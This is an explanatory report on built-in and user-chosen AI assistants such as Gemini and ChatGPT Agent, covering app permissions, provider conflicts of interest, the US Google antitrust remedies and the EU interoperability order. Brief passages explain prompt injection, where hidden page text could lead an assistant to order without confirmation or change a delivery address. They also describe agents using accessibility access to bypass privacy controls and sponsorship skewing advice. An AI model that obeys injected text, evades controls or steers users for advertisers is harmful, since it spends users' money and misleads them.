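# Built-in AI assistants, user-chosen agents and whose interests they serve

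## What separates a built-in assistant from one the user chooses

An AI assistant is a program that takes a request in ordinary words and uses a language model to carry it out in other software, such as by opening apps, filling in forms or adding goods to a basket. A built-in assistant comes with a phone, shop or messaging service and belongs to the company that runs it, as Google's Gemini does on Android phones. A user-chosen agent is one that a person picks, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Perplexity's web browser Comet, and it has to work through platforms that other companies control. The label depends on the platform as well as the product, so Gemini becomes a user-chosen agent when someone installs it on an iPhone.

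Companies, courts and regulators disagree about what each kind of assistant may do and whom it serves. Much of the disagreement is about permissions and money, which matter even in a task as small as ordering dinner.

### One errand, two assistants

In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) describes asking Gemini on a Samsung phone to order food from a nearby restaurant through Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini opened the app, got out of a settings screen, searched for the restaurant, and added the dish to the cart in the right portion size, along with a free dessert. It then stopped and left the payment to him.

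The user gives two of the consents that such an order needs, by approving a dialog that Android shows the first time an assistant tries to operate a given app and by paying. The other consents come from companies. Google tells developers in *Android Computer Control* that it built the underlying framework for assistants that the phone's maker has preloaded and that hold a privileged permission. Google also keeps a list on its servers of the apps that Gemini may operate, with the signing certificate of each app's official version. Siddiqui counted 114 apps for the stable release of Android and 20 more for a test release. The list includes Zomato but not its rival Swiggy, so a customer cannot have Gemini order from Swiggy even if he is willing to allow it.

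The framework works from pictures of the screen, so Zomato did not have to change its app or switch anything on. In the United States, by contrast, Uber and DoorDash took part in Google's early tests, according to Retail TouchPoints' *DoorDash, Uber Test Out True Agentic Ordering in Google Gemini* (2026).

Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT Agent to order a pizza to my house* describes a reporter giving much the same errand to a user-chosen agent, a mode of ChatGPT that operates a web browser. The agent chose Domino's, put three pizzas in the basket, removed two and spent about five minutes trying to open the basket. It added chicken wings to reach a "minimum order value" that the reporter did not recognise. After 15 to 20 minutes, it handed over to him to enter his details and pay. When he named a particular restaurant, the agent gave up on the restaurant's website, searched Deliveroo without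 success and then found the restaurant on Uber Eats.

That trial took place within months of the agent's launch in July 2025, so the agent's slowness is a poor guide to how fast agents are now. The permissions agents need have changed less. ChatGPT Agent needed no privileged permission on a phone and no entry on Google's list, and it could try any site, but each site had to let it in. OpenAI acknowledges this dependence in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), its November announcement of a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details. The user approves every purchase, but websites must also avoid blocking agents by accident, and their fraud systems must recognise an agent's purchase as legitimate.

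Few people yet order through agents, though companies are already competing for the market. Uber completed 320 million rides and deliveries in the last week of October 2026, and agents placed about 500 of the meal orders and booked four of the rides, according to IT之家's *智能体叫车、点外卖“水土不服”，优步、DoorDash高管称没多少人用* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. DoorDash had received a few hundred agent orders in total. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, says outside agents booked Uber's four rides, so the count may well miss built-in assistants that tap through the Uber app on the customer's own phone.

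### The four parties

Every such order involves a user, the assistant's provider, the owner of the operating system, and the app or site the assistant acts on. The operating-system owner mattered little in the pizza order, because ChatGPT Agent ran its browser on OpenAI's machines. That owner matters a great deal on a phone. People generally carry only one phone, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) points out, and a company that wants to serve them on a phone has to get onto that one.

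One company may be several of the parties at once. On a Pixel phone, Google supplies the assistant, the operating system and the phone. If the task involves Gmail or Google Photos, Google also runs the app, and the user is the only party that isn't Google. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, found that Gemini handled Google's services flawlessly, while grocery and coffee orders in other companies' apps took some back-and-forth. This is one reviewer's experience, but it is what one would expect when the same company makes both the assistant and the app.

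DoorDash's ordering agent, launched in September 2026, takes orders by text in Apple's Messages app, searches local restaurants and proposes a cart, as described in The News International's *DoorDash now lets you order food by texting an AI agent* (2026). DoorDash provides both the assistant and the service it acts on, so its agent is unlikely to recommend a cheaper meal on Uber Eats.

An assistant can also shift between being built in and being chosen by the user. When Perplexity brought its Comet browser to Android in 2025, its spokesperson said that many phone makers and wireless carriers had been asking to include it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025). If they did include it, some customers would find Comet already on a new phone, while others would have chosen to install it.

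### Routes of access, and who can close them

An assistant can reach an app by several routes, and a different party holds the key to each.

Privileged system access is the built-in assistant's most powerful advantage. Operating systems block ordinary apps from certain functions, such as waking to a spoken phrase or operating other apps. In Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), a multi-step task starts with a long press on the power button. The operating-system owner and the phone maker, which decides what to preload, grant this access, and either can withhold it. Users can deny it to the built-in assistant but can't give it to a rival. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* lists ordering food among the tasks at stake and reports that Google largely reserved the necessary capabilities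 for itself.

With structured integration, an app offers named actions that an assistant can call. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes Android's version, AppFunctions. A developer marks a feature, such as "create note", as available to agents. A software library generates a machine-readable description of the feature, which Android adds to an index. The assistant searches the index, picks the function that fits the request, and calls it with the details filled in. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) gives the example of a user of a recent Samsung phone who asks Gemini for pictures of her cat. Gemini calls a function in Samsung's Gallery app and shows the result.

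Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that with AppFunctions they are "fully in control". Developers do control which functions their app offers, but they have less control over who may use them. Android grants the permission to call another app's functions "only to authorized system assistants", and a developer who wants Gemini to use an app's functions has to register the app with Google. So although a developer can end access by withdrawing a function, Google can also block it by refusing permission to the caller.

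Screen automation requires less from the app. The assistant takes a screenshot, works out what to do next, taps or types, and then takes another screenshot. On Android it does this on a virtual display in the background, for up to six apps in a session, and the user can watch, take over or stop it. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists three options for the user to choose from, "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". Google describes the preloaded assistant, not the app, as being in control during screen automation.

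A user-chosen agent on the same phone might try to control other apps through Android's accessibility interface, which lets a screen reader for blind people read those apps and press their buttons. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, a rule for apps in its Play store, forbids any use of the interface that lets an app plan and carry out actions on its own. The rule exempts tools for people with disabilities but not general-purpose assistants. Google presented the wording, which took effect on 28 January 2026, as a clarification of existing rules. It argued that apps acting on their own in this way can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

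The dangers are real, and Gemini's own automation is safer in one respect because it runs in a closed-off window with access to only a few apps. But Google has not offered that window to every competitor. The rule therefore protects both users and Gemini, and it is hard to tell from the outside how much Google intended each.

Any assistant that reads screens or web pages is open to prompt injection, in which the AI system follows text in a page, message or file as if it were an instruction from its user. Google warns that hidden text of this kind could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation or change a delivery address. The chicken wings in the pizza order came from something milder, a Domino's sales prompt that was aimed at people but also worked on the agent.

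A user can give an assistant access to a service through a logged-in browser without needing the service's agreement. Vellum's *Skills Reference*, the documentation for an independent assistant, describes how this works with DoorDash. The assistant opens DoorDash's login page in a Chrome window, the user signs in, and the assistant captures the session and uses it for later orders, which it charges to the payment method already on the account. The user can end this access by closing the session, and the site can end it by blocking traffic that it recognises as automated or by going to court, as Amazon did over Comet.

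The remaining route is a service's own programming interface, a channel that the service builds for other software. Grubhub opened one to ChatGPT in June 2026, so users can find a meal and complete the order in the chat (Cansler, 2026, *Wonder-owned Grubhub launches ChatGPT ordering integration*). DoorDash does the same for groceries but keeps the checkout on its own site, according to BetaNews' *DoorDash is bringing grocery shopping directly into ChatGPT*. Apps inside ChatGPT run on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools (Tech Times, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce*). The standard defines how the two sides connect, but the service can still shut its interface, and OpenAI decides which apps appear in ChatGPT. For a restaurant service that wants ChatGPT's customers, OpenAI is therefore in much the same position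 as Google on Android.

### How providers earn their money

A conflict of interest exists when the assistant's provider gains from a choice that is worse for the user. If two restaurants sell the same curry and the more expensive one pays the provider a commission, the provider has a conflict even if the assistant always picks the cheaper one. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish two kinds of intermediary. A representative, such as a lawyer, acts for one side, while a go-between, such as a matchmaker, deals with both and may take something from each. They argue that platforms are go-betweens and will by default build assistants that are go-betweens too. In *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that a system tuned for platform profit cannot also be the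 user's trusted agent. They want agents based on the user's own device, and two of the researchers work for Huawei, which sells such devices.

The law has long dealt with conflicts of this kind through the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for its principal and not for itself or a third party. The principal is normally responsible for what the agent does with the principal's authority, and gets loyalty in exchange. According to Google's help page on screen automation, users are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. The proposals for loyal agents concern whether providers should owe users loyalty in return.

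User-chosen agents have these conflicts too, because their makers also need income. OpenAI (2026) began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans, and then announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It kept its more expensive plans ad-free. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts the price of Go at $8 a month and notes that OpenAI, unlike its largest rivals, has no other business to cover its costs. OpenAI's stated policy is that answers stay "independent and unbiased", but experiments have since measured how sponsorship can affect an assistant's advice.

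That last point weakens the idea that independence brings loyalty. Google made its most capable Gemini agent free in November 2026 (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*), which it could afford because it earns so much elsewhere. An independent firm has to earn its money from the assistant itself. Subscriptions are the cleanest source because the user pays, though they bring smaller temptations. PhoneArena reported a limit of five screen automations a day for people who use Gemini for free, and AI Agent Index's *Comet* lists a free version of Perplexity's browser beside plans at $20 and $200.

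The right-hand column below lists what each provider could gain and is not a record of misconduct. For Apple, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, the middle column describes the established business and some announced terms for the assistant, not the assistant's own earnings.

| Provider | Sources of income that bear on the assistant | Choice that could pay the provider and cost the user |
|---|---|---|
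| Google | Advertising; app-store commissions; Pixel phones; AI subscriptions | Preferring advertisers or Google's own services |
| Apple | Device sales; App Store commissions; subscriptions to its own services | Making it harder to use rival assistants or to leave the iPhone |
| Amazon | Retail sales; fees and advertising from sellers; Prime membership, which in the US includes the assistant Alexa+ | Showing sponsored or own-brand goods and ignoring cheaper shops |
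| Meta | Advertising, which in most countries has drawn on conversations with Meta AI since December 2025 | Prolonging conversations and drawing out details useful to advertisers |
| Microsoft | Software and Copilot subscriptions; cloud services; advertising in Bing and Copilot | Steering work into Microsoft's products or towards advertisers |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions; advertising on the Free and Go plans; a merchant fee on purchases in the chat, announced in September 2025 | Preferring advertisers, or merchants that pay the fee |
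| Anthropic | Subscriptions; usage fees from businesses and developers; a public commitment in February 2026 to keep advertising out of its assistant Claude | Using more paid computation than the task needs |
| Perplexity | Subscriptions | Pushing users to dearer plans, or favouring firms that distribute Comet |

### Defaults, self-preferencing and the Digital Markets Act

Owning the platform gives a provider two further advantages. It can make its own service the default, which runs unless the user changes a setting, and it can favour its own products or services over those of rivals that depend on the platform, a practice called self-preferencing. Swiggy's absence from Google's list is not self-preferencing, since Google runs no competing meal-delivery app. Reserving screen automation for preloaded assistants comes closer, although a phone maker may preload an assistant other than Gemini.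 A separate European case concerned Google's treatment of its own services in Search, and PPC Land (2026) described it in July as still unresolved.

That case falls under the Digital Markets Act, a European Union law that places duties on gatekeepers, very large platform companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a core service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union. The duties apply in advance, whereas antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, according to Bruegel. By mid-2024 the European Commission had designated Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. It had not designated OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity, which therefore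 stood to benefit from the duties without being subject to them. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above those of rivals, and Article 6(7) requires free and effective interoperability, meaning that a rival's software can use the same system functions as the platform's own. Google has had to comply since March 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission issued an order specifying what Article 6(7) requires for AI services on Android. The order covers eleven functions, and users should see the changes from July 2027.

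## Google's default deals and the antitrust cases over them

Google was paying to put its search engine on phones long before companies competed to put AI assistants there. The Justice Department and a group of states sued over those payments in October 2020. The case, *United States v. Google*, produced some of the best public evidence of what a default is worth, and its outcome now limits how Google may distribute Gemini in the United States. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had broken the law by using exclusive deals with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to keep its monopolies in general search and in search text advertising.

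### How a default wins users

A default search engine gets searches both from people who prefer it and from people who never think about it. These groups are hard to tell apart where Google is the default, because most people like Google. Microsoft's Edge browser makes the difference easier to see, because its default is Bing. Mehta's 2024 ruling put Bing's share of searches in Edge at about 80%, while Google handled roughly nine in ten searches nationwide. Some of that gap reflects who uses Edge, since people who strongly prefer Google may already have switched to Chrome.

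An experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues avoids that problem. When they made Google users choose between Google and Bing, hardly any switched to Bing. But when they changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back, which they attributed to inattention.

Half of all searches in the United States ran through defaults covered by Google's contracts, according to Mehta's September 2025 ruling on remedies (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). Another fifth went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and was nearly 95% on mobile devices.

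Google paid its partners a share of the advertising revenue from these searches. The total passed $26 billion in 2021, and Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Phone makers and carriers earned a higher rate if Google was the only search engine they preloaded, so trying out a rival meant giving up income. Nearly all the devices under these contracts earned the highest rate. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that he could not disagree that the payments had discouraged Apple from building its own search engine.

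Default deals can also improve a product by bringing it more users. Google used data from their searches to find more websites, reorder its results and keep them fresh. Better results brought in more searches and advertising money, which helped pay for more default deals. Rivals could not collect data from searches they did not receive. By the time of the trial, Google was the only realistic choice for a partner that wanted a good default, and Mehta held that Google's deals were part of the reason.

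### The case for letting Google pay

The plaintiffs asked Mehta to ban nearly all of Google's search-related payments to distributors. He accepted that a ban might open up the market, but he refused to impose one.

He reasoned that on the first day of a ban, most partners would keep Google because their customers want it. Google would get much the same searches and save tens of billions of dollars. A partner that did switch would probably earn less, since no rival could pay as much and many users would go back to Google. Mozilla feared that such losses could put its Firefox browser out of business. A Samsung executive testified that the company might have to raise prices or remove features, and AT&T and Verizon said the revenue helped them subsidize phones.

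Defaults also spare people a decision, which helps them when the default is what they would have picked. Allcott and colleagues estimated that making Bing the default in desktop browsers would cut Google's share significantly but leave users much worse off overall, because some inattentive people who strongly prefer Google would keep using Bing.

The evidence on phone prices is weaker than the evidence on defaults. It comes from companies that receive Google's payments, and Mehta cited no estimate of how much of the money reaches their customers. He admitted that he could not predict the harms with any certainty, but he thought the risk was large enough to justify not banning the payments.

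Convenience is a good argument for default deals in search but a weaker one for assistants. Mehta found that Google's models had no distinct technical advantage at the time, and OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024 and Gemini had 7%. If Google had paid to make Gemini the default, the default would not have matched what most people were choosing for themselves.

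Mehta also hoped that, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into generative AI companies, Google could no longer simply outbid everyone if a better product came along. He said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover.

### What the final judgment forbids and allows

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its *Final Judgment* (2025) on 5 December 2025. The judgment lasts six years. Its distribution rules apply only in the United States and cover Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Google's generative AI products, including the Gemini app.

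| Part of the deal | Google may not | Google still may |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for the Play Store and other Google apps | Require a phone maker to carry Search, Chrome, Assistant or Gemini in return | Supply Search, Assistant and Gemini in one software package, if the phone maker can switch off those it declines |
| Rivals' products | Pay or license a partner on condition that it keeps out rival search engines, browsers or AI products | Pay for its own products to come preloaded or as the default |
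| Several placements | Make payment for one placement depend on another, on the same device or a different one | Pay for each placement separately |
| Apple and browser developers | Make payment for the default in Safari, say, depend on the default in Siri | Pay for either, if the partner stays free to promote rivals |
| Length | Sign a placement deal that lasts more than a year | Bid again when the year is up |

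The one-year limit may matter most for assistants because they change quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) points out that yearly renegotiation gives AI companies in particular a regular chance to compete for placements. To win one, they still have to match Google's payments or persuade a phone maker to accept less.

Mehta rejected several broader measures. Google keeps Chrome and Android, and it need not show users a screen for choosing a search engine. He also refused to ban self-preferencing. He had never found Google's favouring of its own search product unlawful, and he noted that its competitors distribute their AI in the same way, Meta through Instagram and WhatsApp and Microsoft through Edge. Google may therefore make Gemini the main assistant in Chrome, where the contract rules have little effect because Google has no partner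 to pay.

The judgment also gives rivals some of the advantages Google gained from the defaults. Qualifying companies can get parts of Google's search index and user data at marginal cost. They can also license its search results for five years, for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year and a falling share after that. This access is useful to assistants, which often search the web to answer questions about current prices or events. OpenAI testified that poor results from outside suppliers had led it to build its own index.

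### Why the order covers generative AI

No witness at the first trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought AI chatbots were the likely cause.

Google accepted limits on how it distributes Assistant and the Gemini app, but argued that AI products were otherwise outside the markets in the case. Mehta relied on the remedies in the earlier antitrust case against Microsoft, where the court had protected a newer technology because it could do a similar job to the original products and had a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. He thought chatbots met both conditions because they answer many of the questions people used to type into a search engine, and their makers had the money and technology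 to challenge Google. He also wanted to stop Google from using its dominance in search to win the market for AI products.

The two sides then disagreed about what counts as an AI product. The plaintiffs' definition would have covered any software that uses generative AI, including features of Gmail and Google Photos, while Google's would have covered little beyond Gemini and Assistant. Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* of 5 December 2025, for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, limits the term to products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. Gemini plainly qualifies, but an agent that only ordered meals and booked taxis might not, even though it would compete for the same button on the phone.

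### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026, and in its opening brief it challenges both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," the company argues, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

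The Department of Justice had said the September ruling won "significant remedies", but it and the states filed a cross-appeal on 3 February (Berg, 2026, *DOJ, AGs Lodge Cross-Appeal Over Google Search Remedies*). They say Mehta made a legal error by rejecting the payment ban without deciding whether it was needed, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that, without a ban, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

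The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) takes the same side, arguing that the remedy left in place the mechanism that the 2024 ruling condemned. That is fair, though Mehta removed the exclusivity that had made the payments so powerful.

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear their appeals as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, still carried a notice that the argument had not been scheduled. Meanwhile, the parties are fighting over how to carry out the judgment. Google has told the trial court that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond the court's order, according to Law360's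 *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Two European precedents

The European Union had dealt with both self-preferencing and preinstallation by Google before assistants became an issue.

*Google Shopping* concerned comparison sites, which list what different shops charge for a product. Google put its own comparison service in a box with pictures at the top of its search results, while its ranking algorithms pushed rival services far down. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024.

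EU law sometimes allows a dominant company to treat its own service better than others. The Commission had to show that Google's favouring of its own service departed from competition on the merits and could harm competition. Three facts counted heavily: rivals depended on traffic from Google, users tended to click on the first few results, and rivals could not effectively replace the visitors they lost.

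*Google Android* was about contracts that required phone makers to preinstall Google Search and Chrome if they wanted the Play Store. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018. In 2022, the EU's General Court struck out a separate finding on payments for exclusivity and cut the fine to about €4.1 billion. The Court of Justice upheld that amount on 2 July 2026.

Tying is illegal when a company that is dominant in the market for one product doesn't let customers get it without a second, separate product. The tie must also restrict competition and lack an objective justification. The Commission compared Android phones with Windows phones, which came with Bing, to show the effect of preinstallation. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android phones went to Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows phones.

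The *Shopping* test could apply to an assistant that gives a single answer. The harm may well be greater than in *Shopping*, because a shop the assistant does not choose is not shown at all, but a breach would be harder to prove. In *Shopping*, investigators could point to a visible list and to traffic that fell when rankings changed. With an assistant, they would have to make the same kind of request many times and show that it chooses the provider's own service more often than price or quality can explain. They would also have to show that the provider is dominant, and Google's dominance in search does not automatically make it dominant in assistants.

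The tying test is easier to apply to assistants, because it depends on how the assistant got onto the phone, not on what its answers look like. The likely dispute is whether the assistant and the operating system are separate products. People can download Gemini on an iPhone, which suggests that they are. But the more an assistant does inside the operating system, such as opening and operating apps, the more easily a company can call it part of the system.

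### The contracts behind today's assistants

Google's contract with Samsung for Gemini looks much like its old search deals, but without the exclusivity. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, it applies worldwide and runs from January 2025 to the end of 2027. To earn Google's payments on a new phone, Samsung must preinstall the Gemini app and make Gemini the assistant that responds to "Hey Google" and to a long press of the side button.

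Samsung gets fixed monthly payments that depend on how much people use Gemini, a bounty for each qualifying device activated, and a share of Gemini's subscription and advertising revenue. The court redacted the amounts. Gemini carried no advertisements at the time of the hearing, but the deal already covered revenue from them.

Samsung may offer other assistants and can leave the deal each year, but the usage payments give it a reason to steer customers to Gemini even if another assistant would suit them better. The deal's three-year term exceeds the final judgment's one-year limit, so the companies cannot keep that term for phones sold in the United States.

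Rivals have won placements too, though often less prominent ones. Motorola agreed to preload Perplexity's app, but not on the home screen and without a wake phrase. In 2024 Google had given Motorola marketing money that Motorola could not spend on promoting other companies' assistants.

In December 2024, Apple built ChatGPT into Siri, which can pass requests to it if the user has turned the feature on. When the companies announced the partnership, Bloomberg reported that Apple was giving OpenAI distribution instead of cash.

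Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI over the arrangement in a Texas federal court in August 2025. They allege that the deal is exclusive and gives OpenAI requests from iPhone users that other chatbots need in order to improve. They also accuse Apple of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store. Apple and OpenAI deny that the deal is exclusive and point out that anyone can install Grok on an iPhone. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit in late 2025 but did not decide whether the deal is lawful.

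The claim about requests applies the argument about search data from the Google case to assistants. It is harder to make here because so many people were already choosing ChatGPT for themselves that it would be difficult to tell how much its place in Siri added.

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's own models on Gemini. Those models run Siri AI, which is not available on iPhones in the EU. Apple pays Google for this, about $1 billion a year according to a Bloomberg report from before the announcement. The final judgment's rules on Siri were written for payments from Google to Apple for making a Google product the default, so it is doubtful how far they apply to a Google model used under Apple's name. Google paid Apple $20 billion for search in 2022, so if the appeals court bans such payments, Apple stands to lose far more than it spends on Gemini.

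## Gemini on Android and the EU order to open it to rivals

Gemini is built into Android, while ChatGPT and Claude run on it as apps, as The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android* explains. Gemini responds to "Hey Google", reads the screen and operates other apps. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rivals the same abilities. The order (case DMA.100220) covers Android devices from every manufacturer. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device.

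Google's default deals affect which assistant a phone starts with, while the EU order covers what other assistants can do once users install them.

### What Article 6(7) requires

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to give rivals the same system functions that their own services get. The duty applies to Google's Android, Apple's iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft's Windows, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*. Gatekeepers may still protect the integrity of their systems, but only with measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and that they can justify.

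The article is worded in general terms, so on 27 January 2026 the Commission opened a specification proceeding, which spells out what a gatekeeper has to do to comply. The Commission had six months to finish it. It published draft measures on 27 April and took comments until 13 May.

The result of a specification proceeding is binding, but the proceeding does not decide whether a company has broken the law and cannot end in a fine. If Google ignored the order, the Commission could open a separate non-compliance case, where the maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover. The Next Web puts that at more than $30 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet.

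### The eleven functions

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts the functions into four groups: calling the assistant, working out what the user wants, acting on the request, and using the phone's computing resources at every stage.

| Group | Function | Example of Google's own use | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Circle to Search, Gemini | No |
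| Invocation | Always-on detection of a wake phrase | "Hey Google" | No |
| Context | Central access to app data stored on the phone | AppSearch | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Magic Cue | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Live guidance about what is on the screen | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | AppFunctions | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Computer Control | Yes |
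| Actions | System integration | Changing settings by voice | Yes |
| Resources | Models built into the system | Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | Running a company's own models on the phone | Google's models in AICore | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Finishing a task with the screen off | No |

Suppose a man is cooking and his hands are covered in flour. His phone is on the counter with its screen off. He wants ChatGPT to reorder his usual groceries and add a jar of honey.

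### Calling the assistant

"Hey Google" works with the screen off because many phones have a small chip, a digital signal processor, that listens continuously for a particular sound. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, written for Bruegel before the final decision, Scott Morton (2026) reports that Google has closed this chip to other companies. A cook who wants to use ChatGPT therefore has to wash his hands, unlock the phone and open the app, whereas he could ask Gemini from across the kitchen.

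Under the order, a rival can load a sound model for its own wake phrase. The phrase has to work when the display is off and when the phone is saving battery. The order does not require adding the chip to phones that lack it.

The long press opens Google's service on top of the current app and passes along what the user is looking at. If the cook has a recipe open, he can press and ask for the missing ingredients. If he opens an assistant from its own icon instead, it starts without the recipe.

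### Working out what the user wants

To order "my usual groceries", an assistant needs to see a shopping list or an earlier order. On Android, apps can put such data into AppSearch, a central store on the phone that an assistant can query with a single search. Google has required an assistant to be the phone's default to get access, and only one assistant can be the default at a time, so a rival cannot use AppSearch alongside Gemini. Under the order, Google may no longer require this. Apps and users still choose what to share.

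Context-aware intelligence lets an assistant offer help before anyone asks for it. It combines signals such as location and the contents of the screen, then displays a suggestion in a suitable place. Google's Magic Cue already does this, while a rival without the function can help only when asked. In the Commission's example, someone's partner sends a message asking about a flight, and the phone brings up the flight number from an email. An assistant might also offer to add milk to a shopping list after a message saying there is none left.

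Ambient data is the live stream from the phone's microphone, camera, screen and speakers. The cook could point the camera at an empty honey jar and ask for another one like it. The EU order gives rivals the same real-time access to this data as Google, on the same conditions for consent. Without any of the context functions, ChatGPT would have to ask him which shop he uses, what he normally buys and how much of it, so using it would be no easier than buying the honey himself.

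### Acting in other apps

If the supermarket's app offers an action such as "add to basket" through AppFunctions, an assistant with permission can call it directly. The order lets rival assistants do this too. It also covers the actions Google makes available in Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone, which hold much of what an assistant needs to know about its user.

Many apps offer no such actions, so the assistant has to operate them on screen through Computer Control's virtual window. In the Commission's example, the assistant reads a shopping list in one app, then opens the supermarket's app and orders each item.

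Gemini was "pretty bad" at using apps when the feature first appeared, on Samsung's Galaxy S26, according to an article quoted in Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026). The article also raises the question of whether another company could do better. Other companies can't show whether they could while Google reserves the virtual window for itself.

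If Google's list of apps that Gemini may operate stays in place, a rival with equal access could still be limited to the same apps. In that case, no assistant on the phone could operate a supermarket's app if it weren't on the list.

System integration covers settings and media, so an assistant could pause the cook's podcast while it reads out the total. Losing that would be a nuisance. Losing all the action functions would be a bigger problem, because ChatGPT could still write a shopping list but couldn't do the shopping for him.

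### Using the phone's resources

Filling a basket takes several minutes, and Android restricts what apps may do in the background. If the system stops ChatGPT halfway through, the cook returns to a half-filled basket. The EU order requires Google to apply the same published rules on background work to its own apps and everyone else's.

The other two resource functions concern models that run on the phone, which respond faster than models in a data centre, work without a connection and keep personal data on the device. Google's Gemini Nano, for example, can summarise text and recognise speech. Outside developers can already call such models, so the order mainly gives them a guarantee of equal performance. Rivals can also install their own models, run them under the same conditions as Google's and share them with other apps.

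The benefit will depend on the phone. Scott Morton points out that an assistant designed to process data locally will run poorly on cheap hardware, while one that relies on the cloud will waste an expensive processor. She expects users to learn which assistants suit which phones.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, argues that a gap at any single stage would make fair competition unrealistic. This is true of the four groups of functions. If an assistant cannot act at all, for example, nothing in the other groups can make up for it. But the claim is too strong for individual functions, because one can sometimes replace another. Screen automation can read a shopping list that AppSearch does not hold, and can operate an app that offers no structured actions.

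### Consent and certification

Users decide which assistants to install and which functions each one may use. Google must not make the settings for a rival needlessly cumbersome. Scott Morton traces a similar rule in the draft to earlier cases in which platforms undermined users' choices with permission requests and warnings.

Google may require more than the user's consent for five functions: central access to app data, context-aware intelligence, structured integration, screen automation and system integration. It may limit these functions to assistants that meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity, but it may not add commercial conditions.

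According to *Keeping the Gate*, certification can require an assistant to reason well enough to act on a user's wishes by itself and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", the dangers of an AI system acting on its own, such as prompt injection. Its developer may also have to keep up with newly discovered weaknesses and have procedures for testing against them.

Either Google or an independent certifier can do the assessment. But Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted functions if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. If ChatGPT were suspended, it could still respond to its wake phrase but could not fill the cook's basket.

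| Date | What Google has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certification and invite comments |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start taking applications, with four weeks to assess each one |
| 1 August 2027 at the latest | Open the eleven functions to rivals, in Android 18 |
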